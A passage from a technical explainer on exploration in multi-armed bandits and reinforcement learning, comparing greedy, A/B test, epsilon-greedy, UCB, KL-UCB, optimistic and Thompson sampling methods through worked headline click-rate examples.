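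Bayati and colleagues also ran simulations that used real measurements of 8,000 letters as contexts and made-up reward formulas for 300 options. Greedy choice within a random subset of the options had lower regret than methods that explore deliberately, even when those methods also used a subset. With only 8 options and little variety in the contexts, greedy choice did much worse.

Jedor and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with 2,000 options, of which 64 gave a reward 90% of the time and the rest between 10% and 50% of the time. The algorithms had 5,000 choices, so trying every option once would have used 40% of their choices. By their formula, the greedy algorithm tried about 390 options picked at random, which would include about 12 of the 64 best. It had lower regret than its closest competitor, which explored within a random subset.

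Having more options helps greedy choice only by raising the number of good ones. Greedy choice does badly with one good headline among a thousand poor ones. Upworthy had only four or five headlines per article, while the threshold for tests of that size would have been more than 120. Large shops and video catalogues can easily pass the threshold, but they may still have few good options for a user with unusual tastes.

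### One trial that informs about every option

Greedy choice is safest when each result gives information about all the options. *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, by Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, models the expected reward of option i as ηᵢ + uᵢZ. The learner knows ηᵢ and uᵢ for every option, but not the single number Z.

Suppose one advert earns 2 + Z and another earns 3 − Z, and the true value of Z is 1. A company that starts with an estimate of 0 for Z shows the second advert, expecting to earn 3. That advert earns only 2 on average, so the company infers that Z is about 1, switches to the first advert and earns 3. The same applies to the two headlines whose click rates add up to 11%, with Z as headline A's click rate.

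Whichever option the learner chooses, subtracting ηᵢ from the reward and dividing by uᵢ gives an estimate of Z. The average of these estimates therefore approaches the true value of Z under any rule for choosing options. Mersereau and colleagues prove that a greedy learner settles on the best option with probability one, and their upper bounds on the total loss do not grow with the number of options.

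The guarantee fails if uᵢ is zero for even one option. Suppose the company replaces the second advert with one that earns 2.5 on average whatever the value of Z. If the company estimates that Z is 0, it expects the first advert to earn only 2, so it shows the new one. The results don't depend on Z, so the company never discovers that the first advert earns 3. The model also assumes that the learner already knows how every option depends on Z, and few companies know this about their adverts.

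### What an operator would have to check

A system can more safely skip exploring when it has few choices left to make, which is the easiest condition to check. An article that will get 5,000 more visitors can lose at most 50 clicks by showing them all A instead of B. Splitting them evenly would lose 25 clicks. A greedy site with a 40% chance of showing everyone A, and a 60% chance of showing everyone B, would lose only 20 on average. Over a million visitors, that site would lose 4,000 clicks on average, while testing both options on the first 20,000 visitors would lose about 110, including the small risk of picking the wrong winner.

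If the operator is relying on varied contexts, the records should show that different kinds of people still receive every option. If the operator is relying on having many options, it needs to know how many are close to the best, which it can estimate at least roughly from past tests. If it is relying on links between options, it needs to check for any option whose results give no information about the others. In all of these cases, it also matters whether mistakes hurt some users more than others and whether anyone will later want to use the logs to compare policies.

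Some of these checks need data that a greedy system doesn't collect. In the sports example, the site assumed that fans and other readers react to a headline in opposite ways. To find out whether this is true of B, it has to show B to some fans while its estimates still favour A.

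## How much exploration is enough, and what does random trial cost?

Robbins's 1952 rule, which forces trials less and less often, brings the average loss per choice towards zero, but it doesn't show how small the total loss could be. According to *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), nobody knew until Lai and Robbins published *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (1985). They proved that any method that does well on every problem must keep trying each worse option, at a rate that depends on how hard that option is to distinguish from the best one.

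### The Lai and Robbins bound

The measure of difficulty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For rewards of 0 or 1, where the worse option succeeds at rate p and the best at rate q, it is

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the average evidence that one trial of the worse option gives against it being as good as the best. Suppose headline A's true click rate is 5%, and the site wants to rule out 6%. A click is less likely at 5% than at 6%, so it counts against 5%, by ln(0.05/0.06) = −0.1823. A visitor who doesn't click counts slightly in favour of 5%, by ln(0.95/0.94) = 0.01058. The average is 0.05 × (−0.1823) + 0.95 × 0.01058, or about 0.00094 per showing.

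Over T visitors, a good method must show the worse headline at least about ln T / KL times, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two headlines' click distributions. For a million visitors, ln T is 13.8, so the method must show A, the worse headline, about 14,700 times, which loses about 147 clicks.

The proof compares the real world, where A gets 5% and B gets 6%, with one where A gets slightly more than 6% and B still gets 6%. In the second world A is the best headline, so a good method has to show it to nearly everyone. Only showing A helps distinguish the two worlds, because B's rate is the same in both. If the site drops A after results that are a thousand times likelier at 5% than at 6%, then in the second world it will drop A in about one run in a thousand and show the wrong headline to most of its visitors. With a million visitors still to come, the chance of this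 mistake has to be roughly one in a million. That requires a log-likelihood ratio of ln(1,000,000) = 13.8, and each showing of A adds an average of 0.00094.

A method "does well" in this sense if its regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the true rates are. Always showing B has no regret in the example, but it does badly whenever A is better, so the bound doesn't apply to it. Prior knowledge can also remove the need for endless trials. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) describe an algorithm for two options that is given the better option's rate and the gap between the two rates, but not which option is better. Its regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. A site with that information could rule out the possibility that A's rate is slightly above 6%.

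The bound describes what happens as T grows without limit, and it can mislead at realistic sizes. If B got 5.1% instead of 6%, the formula would give 1.33 million showings of A, more than the one million visitors available. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, prove that regret grows almost linearly at first, while a method has too little data to separate the options. Growth becomes logarithmic only later, and they warn that applications may often not reach that stage. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, ran several algorithms on ratings of ten popular films, with a reward of 1 for a rating of at least four stars. Over 20,000 choices, the algorithms that match the bound in the long run lost only 53% to 81% of the amount it gives. So 147 clicks is a rough guide to the loss over a million visitors, and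 a method could lose less.

### Testing first, then committing

When a site runs an A/B test and then shows one headline to everyone else, researchers call this explore-then-commit. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, give the usual formula for the number of visitors per version:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × 2s²/d²

Here d is the gap that the test should detect, and s² is the variance of one visitor's response, about 0.052 for the headlines. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a two-sided significance level of 5%, which means that two equally good headlines would produce a "significant" difference 5% of the time. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives a power of 80%, which is the chance of a significant result if the true gap is d. For a gap of one percentage point, n is about 8,150 per headline, so the test loses about 82 clicks while it runs.

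If the site then shows whichever headline has the higher average, it picks A about 0.3% of the time. That adds an expected loss of 25 clicks over the remaining 984,000 visitors, bringing the total expected loss to 107 clicks.

This is less than 147, but whoever chose the test's length already knew that the gap was one point. The test also doesn't meet the condition for the bound, because its chance of picking the wrong headline stays at 0.3% however many visitors follow. Over a billion visitors, the same test would lose about 25,000 clicks.

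Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, work out the best test length when the gap is known. For the two headlines and a million visitors, it is about 8,700 visitors each, with a total loss of 106 clicks. The standard test is almost ideal here, but partly by luck, since its formula ignores how many visitors there will be. For an article with 100,000 visitors, the formula still gives 8,150 each, while the best length falls to about 4,600 because fewer people remain to benefit from the result.

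Feit and Berman estimated from 2,101 past website tests that click rates on different page versions average 68%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. For a site expecting 100,000 visitors, the most profitable test has 2,284 visitors per version, while a standard test designed to detect a 2% relative improvement needs 18,468. The smaller test leads to choosing the worse page 10% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the larger one, but it brings in 476 more clicks on average. When the smaller test leads to the wrong choice, the two pages usually have nearly equal click rates.

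Profitable tests can still be long. If headline click rates varied with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, Feit and Berman's formula would give a test of about 21,300 visitors per headline, out of a million visitors in total. Most gaps between headlines would then be smaller than the one percentage point assumed in the standard test.

A site that doesn't know the gap can run the test until one headline has a clear lead. But Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore prove that, for two options with normally distributed rewards, even this kind of even split followed by a final commitment eventually loses twice as much reward as the Lai and Robbins bound. The even split leaves both averages uncertain. Continuing to show the leader soon gives an almost exact estimate of its rate, so comparing the two takes only half as many trials of the other option.

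*Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) recovers this loss with a second round of testing. After a brief test, its algorithm plays the apparent winner for a while to measure it precisely. It then tests the rejected options again and compares them with that measurement before committing for good.

### The price of favouring the incumbent

Many companies replace the incumbent only if the new version's lead is statistically significant. In the headline test, B fails to reach significance 20% of the time, and the site keeps A. This rule has an expected loss of nearly 2,000 clicks, compared with 25 for shipping the version with the higher average from the same data. B is ahead in almost all of the failed tests, so the site keeps A despite evidence for B. If it also discards B, it gets stuck with A about 80 times as often as a site that ships the higher average.

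Feit and Berman argue that significance tests guard against the wrong mistake. They limit how often a company concludes that two equally good versions differ, but swapping one headline for an equally good one loses no clicks. A significance test also doesn't determine which version to use when the result is not significant. Keeping the existing version in that case is a separate convention, which people often adopt because it seems conservative.

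The convention of requiring significance is easier to defend if most changes make a page worse. How common worse changes must be depends on the size of the changes. Suppose the challenger is either one point better than A or one point worse. Requiring significance saves only about 10 clicks when the challenger is worse, because it rarely wins the test anyway, but loses about 1,940 when the challenger is better. The rule therefore gains clicks overall only if a worse challenger is more than about 190 times as likely as a better one.

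When the options differ by a fifth of a point, the same test is much less reliable, and the rule is worthwhile if a challenger is a little over twice as likely to be worse as to be better. Those odds seem plausible on a page that a company has already improved many times. On a page where a large gain is possible, the same threshold causes large losses.

A site's operators can use such beliefs without a threshold. In Feit and Berman's approach, they combine their prior (what they believed before the test) with the results and ship the version with the higher expected reward. If they are less sure about the challenger than about the incumbent, they give the challenger more of the test traffic.

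### A fixed share of random traffic

Instead of a separate test, a site can mix random trials into its normal traffic. The simplest such method is epsilon-greedy, named after the Greek letter ε for the random share. For each visitor:

1. With probability ε, the site shows a headline chosen at random, with all headlines equally likely.
2. Otherwise, it shows the headline with the highest average so far.
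3. It records the result and updates that headline's average.

With an ε of 10%, each of the two headlines gets at least 5% of the traffic, so an unlucky start for B cannot last. But the site also keeps showing A to 5% of visitors after it has ample evidence that B is better. For every million visitors, that means 50,000 showings of A and 500 lost clicks.

The obvious remedy is to reduce ε over time. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyse this schedule for visitor number n:

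ε = min(1, cK/(d²n))

K is the number of options, d is a number no larger than the gap between the best and second-best options, and c is a constant. If c is above 5, the chance of choosing a worse option after n trials eventually falls in proportion to 1/n, so regret grows logarithmically.

For the headlines, with c at 5 and d at 0.01, the first 100,000 visitors all see a random headline, and ε is still 10% at the millionth visitor. Over the million, the random traffic alone loses about 1,650 clicks, more than three times the loss with a constant ε of 10%. The schedule's total loss from random traffic becomes the smaller of the two only after nearly five million visitors. Setting c to 0.5 would cut the loss over the first million to about 280 clicks, but the guarantee of logarithmic regret would no longer apply.

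In their experiments, Auer and colleagues found no value of c that worked reasonably well on all of their problems. Regret grew linearly when c was too small, and logarithmically but with a large multiplier when it was too large. The method was almost always the best they tried when they tuned c separately for each problem and supplied the true gap, but a real site has neither advantage. Lai and Robbins had noticed the same difficulty with Robbins's forced trials, since the best spacing depends on the rates that the site is trying to learn.

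For two options with fixed rates, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Must know in advance | Growth of regret over T visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Nothing | Linear |
| A/B test of fixed length, then the higher average | Nothing | Linear |
| A/B test with the best length | T and the gap | Logarithmic |
| A/B test that stops at a clear lead | T | Logarithmic, about twice the bound |
| Epsilon-greedy, constant ε | Nothing | Linear |
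| Epsilon-greedy, ε falling as 1/n | A lower limit on the gap | Logarithmic |
| Best possible | Nothing | Logarithmic, at the bound |

The growth rate alone is a poor guide. Losses grow linearly under both the fixed A/B test and constant epsilon-greedy, but in the headline example the test loses about 25 clicks per additional million visitors and epsilon-greedy loses 500.

### Random trials among many options

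Random trials show close rivals and obvious failures equally often. Suppose the site has ten headlines: B with a 6% click rate, A with 5%, and eight others with 1%. If the site picks headlines at random for 10% of visitors, each headline is shown at least 10,000 times per million visitors. Showing the eight poor headlines that often instead of B loses 4,000 clicks.

By the Lai and Robbins formula, about 410 showings would be enough to rule out each of the eight poor headlines, for a total loss of about 170 clicks. Ruling out A, the only serious rival, would take 14,700 showings. Random choice shows each poor headline about 24 times as often as necessary and A too few times.

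Auer and colleagues tested methods on a problem with one option that succeeded 90% of the time and nine that succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. Even well-tuned epsilon-greedy did worse than a method based on confidence bounds, which directs trials to options that could still be the best.

### When click rates drift

All of these calculations assume that click rates never change. Slivkins lists several alternatives, in which rates move a little in each round, change abruptly a few times, or drift at random. A site that shows only B cannot detect a change in A's click rate. Even a method that matches the Lai and Robbins bound would show A only about 740 times during the second million visitors if the rates stayed the same, so it would be slow to detect a change in A.

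Suppose that after a million visitors a news event raises A's rate to 8%, while B stays at 6%. A site with 10% random traffic keeps showing A to one visitor in twenty. Once it switches to A, it gets about 19,000 more clicks per million visitors than a site that shows only B. One such change would make up for the clicks lost to random traffic over tens of millions of visitors.

The site also has to discount old data, or it will switch to A late. A's average includes about 50,000 earlier showings at 5%, so it takes 25,000 new ones at 8% to lift that average above B's. Only one visitor in twenty sees A, so this takes 500,000 visitors. If the site averages only the latest 10,000 showings of each headline, it switches after about 67,000 visitors. Averaging fewer showings would let it switch sooner, but with only 1,000 of each, A would look better than B about 16% of the time even if A's click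 rate had stayed at 5%.

### Earning clicks or identifying the best headline

Regret includes every click lost, even during a test. Sometimes those losses hardly matter, for instance when a company tries designs on a small panel before choosing one to use for years. The company's aim is then to find the best design in as few trials as possible, with a small chance of error. This is called best-arm identification, and *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) treats it as a separate problem from regret minimisation.

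The two aims require splitting traffic differently. To minimise regret, a site should show A as rarely as it safely can. To identify the better headline quickly, it should show both about equally often. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore note that an even split is optimal for this when the two options have equally noisy, normally distributed rewards. If the site split all million visitors evenly, it would have practically no doubt about the winner but would have lost 5,000 clicks.

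With one good option and nine equally inferior ones, the best allocation for identifying the good option gives it 25% of the trials and each of the others about 8%. A regret-minimising method would eventually give the good option nearly all the trials. If a site uses the identification allocation until it is confident which option is best and then commits to that option, its long-run regret is at most a third above the Lai and Robbins bound, compared with double the bound when there are two options.

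Finding the best option with a guaranteed limit on errors can take many trials. Balsubramani tested methods for finding the best of 34 image classifiers and the best of 11 language models by scoring one model on one test question at a time. Two adaptive methods proven to pick the wrong model at most 10% of the time used 9 to 15 times the theoretical minimum number of trials. Most of the excess came from stopping rules that made errors much rarer than the 10% allowed. A common shortcut stopped much sooner and still kept errors below the limit in these experiments, but nobody has proved that it always will.

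## How does assuming the best about untried options make a learner try them?

Epsilon-greedy's random trials are as likely to test a poor option as one close to the best. A learner can also explore by always choosing the option with the highest estimated value, if it assumes that untried options are excellent until results show otherwise. The highest estimate will then often belong to an option the learner knows little about, and trying it provides the missing data.

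### Starting every estimate too high

The simplest version is optimistic initialisation:

1. Give every option a starting estimate above any average reward it could plausibly have.
2. Choose the option with the highest estimate.
3. Move that estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the reward received, then return to step 2.

The fraction in step 3 is the step size. If the step size is 0.1 and the estimate is 5, a reward of 1 lowers the estimate to 5 + 0.1 × (1 − 5) = 4.6.

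A standard textbook simulation uses 2,000 random problems with ten options each. The options' true averages come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each reward varies around its option's true average with a standard deviation of 1. The best option is worth about 1.55 on average. Over 1,000 choices, a greedy learner whose estimates start at 0 finds the best option in only about a third of the problems.

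If the estimates start at 5 instead, with a step size of 0.1, the greedy learner explores without any randomness. Almost any reward lowers the estimate of the option it has just tried, so it moves on to one whose estimate is still 5. An option with a true average of 0 takes about 12 trials to fall below 1.55, so the learner tries every option repeatedly during roughly its first hundred choices. During that time it does worse than an epsilon-greedy learner that chooses at random 10% of the time. Later it does better, because it explores less while the epsilon-greedy learner keeps making random choices.

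The same settings work badly for the two headlines. A click rate can't exceed 1, so the site could start both estimates at 1. Each showing without a click then multiplies the estimate by 0.9, so 27 in a row bring it below 0.06. But 27 showings are far too few to tell a 5% click rate from a 6% one. In 27 showings of each headline, B gets more clicks than A only 44% of the time, A gets more 32% of the time, and they tie the rest of the time. A higher starting value would only postpone the comparison, because with this step size the latest 27 showings always carry about 94% of the weight in the estimate.

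Plain averages use all the data, but they remove the optimism even sooner, because after one showing the average is just the first result. The site can keep the optimism for longer by counting a very large starting value as one extra result. If that value is 100, the estimate after n showings is (100 + clicks)/(n + 1), which is still about one percentage point too high after 10,000 showings. The site would drop A after roughly that many showings, having lost about 100 clicks, with practically no risk of lock-in.

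This loses about as few clicks as the best A/B test, but the starting value has to suit the gap between the two click rates. If A's rate were 5.9% and B's were 6%, B's estimate would have a roughly 3% chance of falling below A's true rate at some point, which could leave the site stuck on A. The optimism also prompts exploration only at the start, so the site would miss a later rise in A's click rate.

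### A bonus that grows back

Upper confidence bounds restore optimism about an option while the learner neglects it. The version by Auer and colleagues, UCB1, tries every option once and then always chooses the one with the highest score:

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of choices so far, and n is the number of times the learner has chosen this option. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks when the learner tries this option and grows slowly when it tries others.

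Suppose that 900 of the first 1,000 visitors saw A and clicked 5% of the time, while 100 saw B and clicked 3% of the time. A greedy site would keep showing A. UCB1 gives A a score of 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17 and B a score of 0.03 + 0.37 = 0.40, so it shows B. It cannot stop showing B permanently. If it did, B's n would stay fixed while ln t kept growing, so B's bonus would grow without limit. A's bonus would shrink towards zero, and B's score would eventually overtake A's.

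For rewards between 0 and 1, Auer and colleagues prove that the expected regret after T choices is at most

Σ (8 ln T / Δᵢ) + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δᵢ

where Δᵢ is the gap between the best option and worse option i, and the sums run over all the worse options. The learner doesn't need to know the gaps or T. In the proof, UCB1 can choose a worse option only if at least one of these holds:

- The best option's score is below its true average.
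- The worse option's observed average is too high by more than its bonus.
- The worse option's bonus is still more than half the gap.

The UCB1 algorithm adds a margin for uncertainty to each option's estimated reward and picks the option with the highest total. It can pick a worse option only if the best option's estimate is too low by more than its margin, the worse option's estimate is too high by more than its margin, or the worse option has had too few trials for its margin to be small. The first two are so unlikely that, over any number of choices, they account for only a few expected mistakes per option. The third stops being true once the worse option has had 8 ln T / Δ² trials, where T is the total number of choices and Δ is the difference between the two options' true average rewards.

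For the headlines, 8 ln T / Δ² is about 1.1 million showings of A, more than the total number of visitors. The regret bound is about 11,050 clicks, but showing A to everyone would lose only 10,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful for a single article.

UCB1 does better than its guarantee, but still not well. At the millionth visitor, a headline that has been shown 10,000 times still has a bonus of about 0.053, five times the gap between A and B. If the observed averages matched the true rates, UCB1 would show A to about 114,000 of the million visitors and lose about 1,140 clicks. Epsilon-greedy with a 10% random share loses less than half as many clicks through its random traffic.

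### Tighter bounds for rare clicks

UCB1's bonus is so wide partly because it has to be safe for any reward between 0 and 1, including a coin flip, which has a variance of 0.25. The variance of a 5% click rate is only about 0.05, so its average settles down much faster. Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, use a bound that takes this into account. An option's score is the largest value q for which

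n × KL(average, q) ≤ ln t

KL is the same divergence as in the Lai and Robbins bound. The score is the highest click rate that the option's record has not yet ruled out, and a rate is ruled out once the evidence against it reaches ln t.

*Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) describes ordinary UCB as the same method with a cruder measure of evidence, 2(p − q)², in place of KL(p, q). For rates of 5% and 6%, the cruder measure counts only about a fifth as much evidence per showing. UCB with this measure has a bonus of √(ln t / 2n), half as wide as UCB1's. The table compares the three versions for the headlines, again assuming that the observed averages match the true rates:

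| Method | Bonus after 10,000 showings, at the millionth visitor | Showings of A in a million | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 0.053 | 114,000 | 1,140 |
| UCB with half the bonus | 0.026 | 43,000 | 430 |
| KL-UCB | 0.012 | 12,000 | 120 |

KL-UCB loses close to the 106 clicks that the best A/B test loses, but the test's designer had to know the gap in click rates in advance. Garivier and Cappé prove that for rewards of 0 or 1, KL-UCB's regret matches the Lai and Robbins bound in the long run. Their proof uses a threshold of ln t + 3 ln ln t, but they recommend ln t in practice. At a million visitors, the extra term would raise the threshold by more than half.

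Another simulation used ten options with success rates between 1% and 10%, to imitate internet advertising. Over 20,000 choices, KL-UCB's regret was about equal to the Lai and Robbins bound. KL-UCB beat ordinary UCB by more than it had in a test with two options that succeeded 80% and 90% of the time.

Auer and colleagues had already tried a variant, UCB1-Tuned, that estimates each option's variance from the data. It did much better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it. After running 50,000 simulations of each method, Garivier and Cappé called UCB1-Tuned very risky. They found that 1,000 simulations or fewer gave unreliable results and usually made risky methods look too good, because a small set can easily miss the few runs in which an unlucky start keeps the best option out of use for a very long time. A company that compares algorithms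 on a handful of past tests would have the same problem.

### What happens if the bonus stops growing

The ln t in these formulas may look like a technical detail, but a learner without it can lock in. Banihashem and colleagues study customers who score two products within the range

average review ± √(η / n)

where n is the number of reviews and η is a fixed number. A larger η allows for more uncertainty. UCB1 corresponds to customers who always use the top of the range, with an η of 2 ln t that keeps rising.

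Suppose customers use the top of the range with an η of 1, and each product starts with five reviews. The better product satisfies 60% of buyers and the worse one 50%. The better product has a 1% chance of starting with five bad reviews, which would give it a score of 0 + √(1/5), or about 0.45. That score cannot change until somebody buys the product. The worse product's score tends towards 0.5 and usually stays above 0.45 on the way, so in most such cases nobody ever buys the better one. Under UCB1, the better product's bonus would be 1.36 after 100 customers and would keep rising.

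Banihashem and colleagues prove that the probability of failure is at least e^(−O(η)), provided that neither success rate is close to 0 or 1 and the initial reviews don't already make the better product obvious. A larger η can therefore reduce the risk exponentially but cannot remove it. The bound holds even if different customers use different points in the range.

Regret also has a proven upper limit when all customers use the top of the range. One part of the limit is proportional to the number of customers, T, but shrinks exponentially as η grows. The other part is proportional to η/Δ and doesn't depend on T. A platform that knows how many customers to expect could therefore use a fixed η, as long as it is large enough, on the order of ln T. With any smaller fixed value, the expected loss grows in proportion to T.

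Pessimism doesn't help customers explore. If they judge each product by the bottom of its range, the guaranteed risk of failure has the same form as for greedy customers, however pessimistic they are, provided the products start with enough reviews. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty most penalises the product with fewer reviews, which is the one customers need to learn more about.

A small share of optimists largely prevents the failure. Suppose a random share q of customers use the top of the range, while everyone else can use any point in it, including the bottom. The part of the limit that was proportional to η/Δ is now proportional to η/(qΔ). If one customer in twenty is an optimist, that part is 20 times as large, but it still doesn't grow with the number of customers. The optimists buy the better product often enough for its reviews to convince the others. They must still be more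 optimistic when there are more customers, because the part of the limit proportional to T remains.

### Optimism about later rewards

In many problems, an action matters mainly because of where it leads. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, stores an estimate for each action in each situation, or state. The estimate covers the immediate reward and the rewards that follow. After each action, the learner moves the estimate towards

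reward received + γ × highest estimate in the next state

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If untried actions have high estimates, the update passes that optimism back to the actions that lead to them. A robot that has already searched a room would cross it again to reach an untried door, because the door's high estimate has raised the estimates of the steps towards it.

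Even-Dar and Mansour prove in *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning* that a purely greedy learner of this kind reaches a near-optimal policy with high probability if its starting values are large enough. The total discounted reward cannot exceed the maximum single reward divided by 1 − γ, which is 10 if rewards go up to 1 and γ is 0.9. To keep an estimate at or above that limit for its first T updates, the learner has to start it at the limit divided by the product of (1 − step size) over those updates.

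With a constant step size of 0.1, an estimate must start at about 6 × 10⁴⁶ to stay above 10 for 1,000 updates. With step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, starting at 10,010 is enough. Even-Dar and Mansour's proof requires step sizes that shrink and a learner that can get from any state to any other. A robot that can fall down a stairwell would not meet the second condition.

The learner still has a small risk of ending up with a poor policy, because the starting values eventually lose their effect. Even-Dar and Mansour also propose incremental Q-learning, which adds a bonus to each action. The bonus grows each time the learner passes over the action in the same state and returns to zero when the learner picks it. The learner therefore keeps trying every action, but the share of inferior choices tends to zero.

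*R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) applies optimism to a model of the environment. The agent starts with a model in which every action in every state earns the maximum possible reward. It makes the best plan under that model, follows it, and corrects the model using what it observes. If the plan earns as much as the model predicts, the agent is already doing well. If it earns less, the agent has found an error in the model, and correcting it improves later plans. R-MAX reaches a near-optimal average reward in polynomial time, which means the time needed grows as a power of the problem's size rather than exponentially.

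The designer mainly needs to know the maximum reward to set up R-max's optimism. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) reports that, in tasks up to 50 steps long, knowing the maximum reward was also enough for a method that draws its estimates at random from an optimistic prior.

An optimistic learner spends time on states that turn out to be worthless. *Optimistic Temporal Difference Learning for 2048* (2021), which applies optimistic starting values to a number puzzle, notes that they may lengthen training significantly. The learner first has to visit rarely seen states and lower their estimates before it can exploit the best ones.

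### Why neural networks lose their optimism

When a learner stores each action's estimate separately in a table, an untried action's estimate stays high until the learner tries it. A neural network calculates all its estimates from shared weights, so lowering one action's estimate can also lower the estimates of untried actions. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes a related difficulty in simpler models with shared weights, where a designer can set the starting estimates only indirectly.

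A designer who starts a neural network with high estimates for every action cannot count on untried actions keeping them. In *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) took ten small networks whose outputs started near 3 and trained them on the same data points. Away from those points, the outputs then differed widely from one network to another.

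Most networks don't start out optimistic, because the usual starting weights give estimates near zero, the lowest possible value if no reward is negative. Rashid and colleagues give an example with two actions, where one always earns a reward of 0.1 and the other always earns 1. A greedy agent that starts both estimates at zero picks its first action at random. That action's estimate rises above zero, so the agent repeats the action forever. It has a 50% chance of getting stuck with the 0.1 reward, even though the rewards aren't random.

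Their remedy keeps the optimism outside the network. The agent chooses actions by

network's estimate + C / (N + 1)ᴹ

where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, and C and M are positive constants. With a C of 1 and an M of 2, the 0.1 action scores 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 after one trial, once the network has learned its reward. The untried action scores 1, so the agent tries it next. The same bonus also enters the estimates for earlier actions, which gives the agent a reason to return to states where it hasn't tried everything. The difficulty is counting: an agent that sees camera images may never meet exactly the same state twice, so it needs approximate counts of similar ones.

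In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) replace counts with networks that estimate their own uncertainty about long-term reward. They found that these estimates are fragile too. In a simple curve-fitting test, an ensemble of ten networks gave low uncertainty estimates in the gaps between clusters of data, where it had no training data. They therefore added fixed random functions to the networks, chosen so that uncertainty grows with distance from the data. In sequential tasks, however, standard training let these functions add noise to the reward signal, so they trained the reward and uncertainty estimates separately.

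The networks also became less able to learn. As an agent explores, uncertain places become familiar, so the networks have to keep adjusting to a changing target. In a maze without rewards, a growing share of their neurons became inactive, and the agent eventually stopped reaching new areas. Periodically moving the weights partway back to random values kept it exploring.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues combined these changes in a method called DEVOTE. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot earns rewards for moving towards a goal, but a wall blocks the direct path. Pushing against the wall is a local optimum, since every small detour earns less. DEVOTE achieved higher average returns than four other methods in this task and in one where a robot arm must lift and place an object. These averages come from only five runs per task, and nobody has yet proved a guarantee for DEVOTE like those for UCB1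 and R-max.

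## How does Thompson sampling keep neglected options alive?

UCB1 and KL-UCB add a margin to each option's estimate and choose the option with the highest total. Thompson sampling instead draws a random value for each option from the range of click rates that are plausible given the data, then chooses the option with the highest draw. An option with little data has a wide range, so it is sometimes chosen even when its average is low.

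For clicks, the range is usually a Beta distribution, which is a curve over all rates between 0 and 1. Beta(a, b) gives each rate θ a weight proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1). Its mean is a/(a + b), and it gets narrower as a and b grow. Beta(1, 1) is flat and treats every rate as equally likely. If the site starts with that prior for each headline, the algorithm is:

1. For each headline, draw a rate at random from Beta(clicks + 1, showings without a click + 1). This distribution is the headline's posterior, meaning the belief about its click rate after the data.
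2. Show the visitor the headline with the highest draw.
3. Add the result to that headline's counts and return to step 1 for the next visitor.

Suppose the site has shown each headline 100 times, and A has 7 clicks while B has 4. The posteriors are Beta(8, 94) and Beta(5, 97). Most draws for A fall between 3% and 14%, and most draws for B fall between 2% and 10%. B's draw is higher about 19% of the time, so B gets about 19% of the traffic. This is also the probability that B is the better headline, given the data and the prior. A greedy site would show A to the next visitor. If the true rates are 5% for A and 6% for B, there is about a three in four chance that it would never show B again.

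B recovers because A's draws fall and cluster around 5% as the site collects more data on A. Until another visitor sees B, its draws still come from Beta(5, 97), and about 43% of them are above 5%. If later clicks arrive at exactly the true rates, B's share passes one half within the first 1,000 visitors. It reaches about 70% by 2,000 visitors, almost 90% by 5,000 and over 99% by 100,000. Over a million visitors, the site shows A roughly 6,000 times and loses about 60 clicks, half as many as with KL-UCB under the same assumption. The true average loss would be higher, because this calculation leaves out runs in which B has a long spell of bad luck.

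Thompson sampling also spends few trials on options that are clearly worse. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options: one has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, another in 400 of 1,000, and a third in one of three. Epsilon-greedy's random trials go equally often to the second option and the barely tested third. Thompson sampling chooses the first option 82% of the time, the third 18% of the time, and the second almost never.

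### Neglect and revival

Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for allocating patients to treatments. According to Russo and colleagues, academics largely ignored it for decades, although several researchers rediscovered it independently.

*A modern Bayesian look at the multi-armed bandit* (Scott, 2010) helped revive Thompson sampling under the name randomized probability matching. Scott simulated websites with ten versions of a page, whose success rates lay between 0 and 10%. Data arrived in batches of about 1,000 visitors. Splitting traffic equally until one version had a 95% chance of being best lost more than ten times as many successes as Thompson sampling did.

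Scott also compared Thompson sampling with the Gittins index, a rule that earns the most on average when each reward counts for a fixed fraction less than the one before. Over 10,000 choices, it earned less than the Gittins index but ended on the best option more often. Like Rothschild's seller, the Gittins index can keep playing an inferior option forever.

The year after Scott's article, Chapelle and Li, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, tested the method at Yahoo. Their advertising experiment used real users, pages and 66,373 real adverts, but a model generated the clicks. The algorithms learned from new data once an hour:

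| Method, at its best setting | Regret in click rate |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, with narrowed posteriors | 3.72% |
| Thompson sampling, standard | 3.81% |
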